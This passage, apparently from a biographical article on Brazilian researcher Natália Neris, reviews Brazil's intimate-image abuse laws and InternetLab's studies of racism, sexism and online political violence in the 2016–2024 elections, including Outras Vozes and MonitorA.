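Neris and her co-authors reject the idea that the internet was a "land without law". Brazil had usable rules, but cost, procedure and officials' attitudes kept many victims from using them. They criticise legislators for automatically attaching prison sentences to each new crime, and for the Top 10 cases they favour education about gender and sexuality. They warn that campaigns to ban the discussion of gender in schools could do more to perpetuate the problem than the lack of a specific criminal offence.

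They were open to some legal changes. At first they thought the Maria da Penha Law did not need to mention intimate images, because it already covered psychological and moral violence. After seeing how rarely anyone used it, they decided that an explicit reference might help. They also recognized arguments against private prosecution, but reported Truzzi's objection that the state should not pursue such an intimate matter against the victim's wishes.

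Weiblen (2021), a state prosecutor, takes a firmer position, arguing that a specific crime is necessary because other deterrents do not work. The São Paulo evidence supports him on the obstacles facing adult victims, but gives little reason to think that a new offence would have helped the girls in Grajaú.

Congress chose to criminalise the practice through Law 13,718 of September 2018, which created Article 218-C of the Penal Code. The article sets a prison term of one to five years for publishing or sharing scenes of sex, nudity or pornography without the victim's consent. The sentence rises if the offender has or had an intimate relationship with the victim, or acts for revenge or humiliation. Prosecutors can bring the case themselves, so victims no longer face a six-month deadline or need to hire a lawyer. But victims also lose the choice of whether to prosecute, as Truzzi had feared.

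In December 2018, Law 13,772 made it a crime to record nudity or private sexual acts without permission. It also added the violation of intimacy to the Maria da Penha Law's definition of psychological violence, a change similar to one proposed in a bill the book discusses. The research coordinator wrote on GenderIT, a feminist website on internet policy, that the team had used the book in workshops and in position papers on bills. No source found so far credits Neris or the book with either law.

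In June 2025, the Supreme Federal Court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for unlawful content generally if they fail to remove it after a private notice, but offences against honour still require a court order. Victims of intimate-image abuse could already use the notice procedure, so they may gain more from a new duty on social networks. Once a court has found a post offensive, the networks must remove identical copies on notice, without a new judgment. Private messages remain under the old rule, so the decision can do less about images that spread through WhatsApp.

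## Observing race, gender and technology in elections

For *O corpo é o código*, Neris and her colleagues read court rulings that came long after the abuse. During the 2016 municipal election campaign, InternetLab tried a faster method, following online arguments about race, gender, class and sexuality. Neris coordinated the project, which led to *Outras Vozes* ("Other voices") in 2017.

Neris and Valente mainly wanted to preserve a record of online debates, which are hard to reconstruct later because posts get buried in feeds and people delete pages or close their accounts. Earlier elections had shown the kind of material that could be lost. After Dilma Rousseff won the presidency in 2010, for example, hostile posts on Twitter blamed voters from the Northeast, and counter-campaigns and court cases followed.

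### Following 33 activists

Before the campaign, the team drew up a list of human rights activists around the country. From 26 August to 30 October 2016, it read their posts on Facebook and Twitter to see which issues caught their attention. Each week the researchers chose some of these issues, often contacted the people involved, and wrote a bulletin, for a total of seven.

The list includes 33 activists from 13 states and the Federal District, 14 of whom are in the Northeast. It gives each activist's field, usually gender, race or sexuality. None is listed under class, although the report's title includes the word. Sâmia Bomfim, one of the 33, was also running for São Paulo's city council, and the abuse she received is among the report's examples.

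Activists against racism and sexism are good at spotting them, and could alert the team to local disputes that a search of national newspapers might have missed. But this method gave the team less information about campaigns in which nobody complained, and about attacks on candidates the activists did not follow.

### Racism and sexism in the campaign

Some of the worst incidents began offline. The mayor of Rio de Janeiro, Eduardo Paes, accompanied by his party's candidate for mayor, handed a Black woman the keys to a flat and told her to have plenty of sex in the bedroom, then suggested that the crowd queue up. Neris and Valente interpret this as racism and sexism combined. They cite Lélia Gonzalez, whose speeches to the Constituent Assembly Neris had studied, on the domination of Black women in such relations.

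In Minas Gerais, a campaign coordinator wrote on Facebook that she was falling ill because a rival was at a "macumba", a word often used as an insult for Afro-Brazilian religions. The rival was visiting a Black Catholic brotherhood, which also describes itself as a quilombo community. Its members published a reply condemning the post as racism and religious intolerance.

Attackers took down the website that held the proposals of Márcio Black, a Black candidate for São Paulo's city council, by overloading its server with traffic. He moved the site to a more secure server, but the attacks continued. Black told the team that his race was the main motive, although he thought the growth of his campaign had also worried rivals. Neris and Valente do not identify the attackers, so his explanation is plausible but unproven.

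Women running for city councils said that men touched them while they handed out leaflets and that strangers insulted them on social media. People had told Bomfim that she deserved rape and torture.

The best documented case is from Natal, where council candidate Jaufran Siqueira posted a meme against feminists that many people read as a reference to violence. The regional electoral court received almost 2,000 complaints, and the electoral courts fined him R$10,000. His party began to expel him but then let him keep running, and he lost the election.

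Neris and Valente believe that such incidents affected the candidacies to some degree, though they accept that nobody could measure the effect precisely. The Natal case supports the narrower claim that publicity on social media can push courts and parties to act. It does not show that Siqueira lost because of the meme, since many people also supported him and most council candidates lose anyway.

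### Lists, matching apps and the state's own apps

For Neris and Valente, the 2016 elections were new in how much civil society groups used technology to promote candidates and causes. The simplest tools were lists. VoteTrans listed candidates who were *travestis* or transsexual people, and Rádio Yandê, an Indigenous media outlet, listed Indigenous candidates. Denilson Baniwa, who helped make the Yandê list, said that Indigenous people had also run in earlier elections, but a larger digital network now made them more visible.

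#MeRepresenta ("Represent me") was a more ambitious tool. The website asked council candidates for their positions on 14 human rights issues, including racial quotas, abortion and the demilitarisation of the police. Voters answered the same questions and received a list of candidates who agreed with them. The organisers counted 150,000 users and 889 candidates from 35 parties.

Those candidates came from 244 of Brazil's more than 5,500 municipalities, and volunteers had pursued answers in only six cities. The answers are therefore weak evidence about candidates in general. Evorah Cardoso, one of the organisers, told the team that the effect on results was hard to measure and might only appear in later elections. She hoped to publish the answers so that voters and campaigners could hold the winners to them.

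Some candidates also put campaign profiles on dating apps such as Tinder and Happn, which gave them free access to young voters. Neris and Valente found nothing in electoral law against this, but wondered whether a paid account would break the ban on paid online advertising. They were more concerned that a candidate could fake interest in other users to win their votes. Users, especially those outside sexual norms, might feel comfortable on an app because they expected everyone there to be looking for a partner.

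The state's apps were more administrative. The Superior Electoral Court, which oversees Brazilian elections, offered eleven in 2016. One helped voters find their polling place, another took reports of campaign irregularities, and a third let anyone check the result from a polling station by scanning a code. Regional courts added their own, including an app in Mato Grosso for reporting undeclared campaign money.

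### Who could take part

All these tools depended on internet access. Neris and Valente argue that the new media had given women, Black people and LGBT people more of a voice, but that these groups had the highest proportions of people with limited or no access. They knew of no Brazilian research that specifically measured access by race or sexuality, so they used Brazilian figures on income and region and a study from the United States.

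In the American study, 81 per cent of white people had internet access at home, compared with 68 per cent of Black people. The gap remained among people earning less than US$20,000 a year, at 58 and 50 per cent. These figures don't show the size of any racial gap in Brazil, but they are a good reason not to treat income as a substitute for race when measuring access.

Neris and Valente also left open whether groups spreading hatred or those defending human rights would gain more from the technology, as both were growing. Money was a problem, since #MeRepresenta would need crowdfunding to follow the politicians who won. The state's capacity was also uneven. In state capitals, 96 per cent of city governments had an information technology department, compared with only 41 per cent in the interior.

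### The 2018 elections

Neris coordinated a second edition of *Outras Vozes*, on the 2018 national elections, with Valente, Francisco Brito Cruz and Thiago Oliva as collaborators. It came out in 2019, so she was still working with InternetLab the year after her article in *Sur*.

This time the team gathered information through its own contacts, Google Alerts for terms such as "racism" and "trans candidacies", and requests to public bodies, rather than following a fixed list of activists. It also drew on TretAqui.org, a website that InternetLab and other organisations had set up to collect reports of hate speech by or against candidates.

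Neris and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to be exhaustive or to produce numbers, and their material supports that caution. TretAqui.org received 564 complaints, of which at least 30 per cent concerned old videos or news stories about Jair Bolsonaro, who went on to win the presidency. Some of his statements dated from 1999. The complaints indicate what worried the people who knew about the site and wanted others to see those statements. As Neris and colleagues point out, the complaints do not prove that Bolsonaro used violent language more than other candidates did.

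Other channels gave very different impressions, and which group seemed most at risk depended partly on where people chose to report. The team asked nine public defenders' offices how many complaints they had received about political intolerance. Three replied, reporting 12, 12 and five. SaferNet counted 39,316 reports of online abuse, more than double its figure for the 2014 election. Between the two rounds of voting, SaferNet's reports of xenophobia rose by 2,369.5 per cent, while those of violence or discrimination against women fell by 14 per cent. On TretAqui.org, however, complaints about discrimination against women were common.

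The second edition is therefore most useful for its individual cases. A Senate candidate in Ceará went to the Federal Police after someone spread intimate photographs of her during the campaign, the same abuse that Neris had studied in court rulings. The edition also covers Women United Against Bolsonaro, a Facebook group that intruders took over, and the consequences for the women who ran it. It uses the term "discriminatory discourse" for much of the material because its authors considered the meaning of "hate speech" unsettled.

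### From *Outras Vozes* to MonitorA

In 2019 the team had just begun a project on that question with the Indian organisation IT for Change, and with funding from Canada's International Development Research Centre. The project later included MonitorA, an observatory of online political violence that InternetLab and the women's rights magazine *AzMina* started in 2020. This is the clearest link between the two lines of election research, and Valente also worked on both. However, no source found so far describes MonitorA as a direct continuation of *Outras Vozes*.

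MonitorA used automated collection instead of the activists' posts. *Monitora* (Gomes, Libório and colleagues, 2021) followed 175 candidacies in the 2020 municipal elections, 147 of women and 28 of men, chosen to vary in race, age, sexuality, region and politics. Between 27 September and 29 November, the team gathered about 1.6 million tweets, 632,000 Instagram comments and 50,000 YouTube comments, then searched them for offensive terms and read a selection of the results.

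In four days of the second-round campaign, the team found 2,390 tweets that contained an offensive term and had at least one like or retweet. Reading them showed that only 415, about 17 per cent, specifically targeted the women candidates. A count based on the word list alone would have greatly exaggerated the abuse they received.

The word list could also miss abuse. Benedita da Silva, one of the four members of the Black caucus in the Constituent Assembly, was running for mayor of Rio de Janeiro. Some users compared her to animals, while one apparent supporter tried to comfort her by saying she was not a Black woman. Gomes and colleagues regard the comment as racist because it treats being Black as an insult.

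For the first month of the campaign, the team sorted 1,261 offensive tweets against women by their main theme. It classed 535 as moral attacks, 341 as fatphobia, 232 as attempts to discredit the candidate and three as racism. The last figure probably understates the racism, because giving each tweet a single main category hides combinations such as race and gender, which the study set out to find. The team also found several forms of racism in its closer reading of tweets to da Silva.

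The team also compared attacks on six women with attacks on their six male opponents. Users mostly insulted the women's looks, morals or private lives, and criticised the men's conduct in office or in business. This is good evidence that the kind of abuse differed, but weaker evidence about the amount, because the team analysed only the tweets that attracted the most engagement.

The totals don't describe a typical candidate either. The researchers added da Silva and Manuela D'Ávila, who was running for mayor of Porto Alegre, to the first phase because both had already reported attacks. D'Ávila then received 90 per cent of the attacks on Twitter in the four days mentioned above. The data exclude Facebook because the team had the resources to collect from only one of Facebook and Instagram. They also exclude private messages and comments that candidates had deleted before the daily collection.

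MonitorA was still clearly better than *Outras Vozes* for measuring abuse, because other researchers could see how the team chose its candidates and what it counted. Neither method can show that online attacks drove women out of politics or changed votes. That would require evidence of what candidates and voters did afterwards, and a comparison with similar candidates who were not attacked.

The credits of the 2020 study do not name Neris; the Blenda Santos they list is a different person. InternetLab's *Relatório Anual 2020* lists both Neris and Fernanda Martins as coordinators of Inequalities and Identities that year, but its closing credits name Martins, and not Neris, among the research coordinators. This suggests that Martins took over from Neris during 2020 or soon afterwards. Martins, not Neris, co-wrote the MonitorA study.

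### Later editions

MonitorA continued in the next two elections. In 2022, the news organisation Núcleo Jornalismo joined the partners, and the project also analysed how well Brazil's law on political violence against women had worked in the campaign, as InternetLab's *MonitorA* (2023) explains. Neris is not among that report's researchers and writers. A laboratory at the Federal University of Bahia joined for the 2024 municipal elections, which InternetLab's *MonitorA* (2025) covers. No source found so far credits Neris with work on that edition either.

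*Casos de violência política de gênero online*, by ITS Rio, a technology research institute, reports that women received 68.2 per cent of the offences that MonitorA found in the second round in 2024. The percentage means little without the number of women and men in the sample. In 2020, for instance, women's candidacies made up 84 per cent of those monitored. In a similar sample, a 68 per cent share of the offences would mean fewer offences per woman than per man.

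### Public statements on algorithms and race

There is no known signed article, interview or recorded talk in which Neris discusses algorithmic discrimination. The closest she is known to have come to discussing race in technology policy is the passage on unequal internet access that she and Valente published in 2017, in the first edition of *Outras Vozes*.
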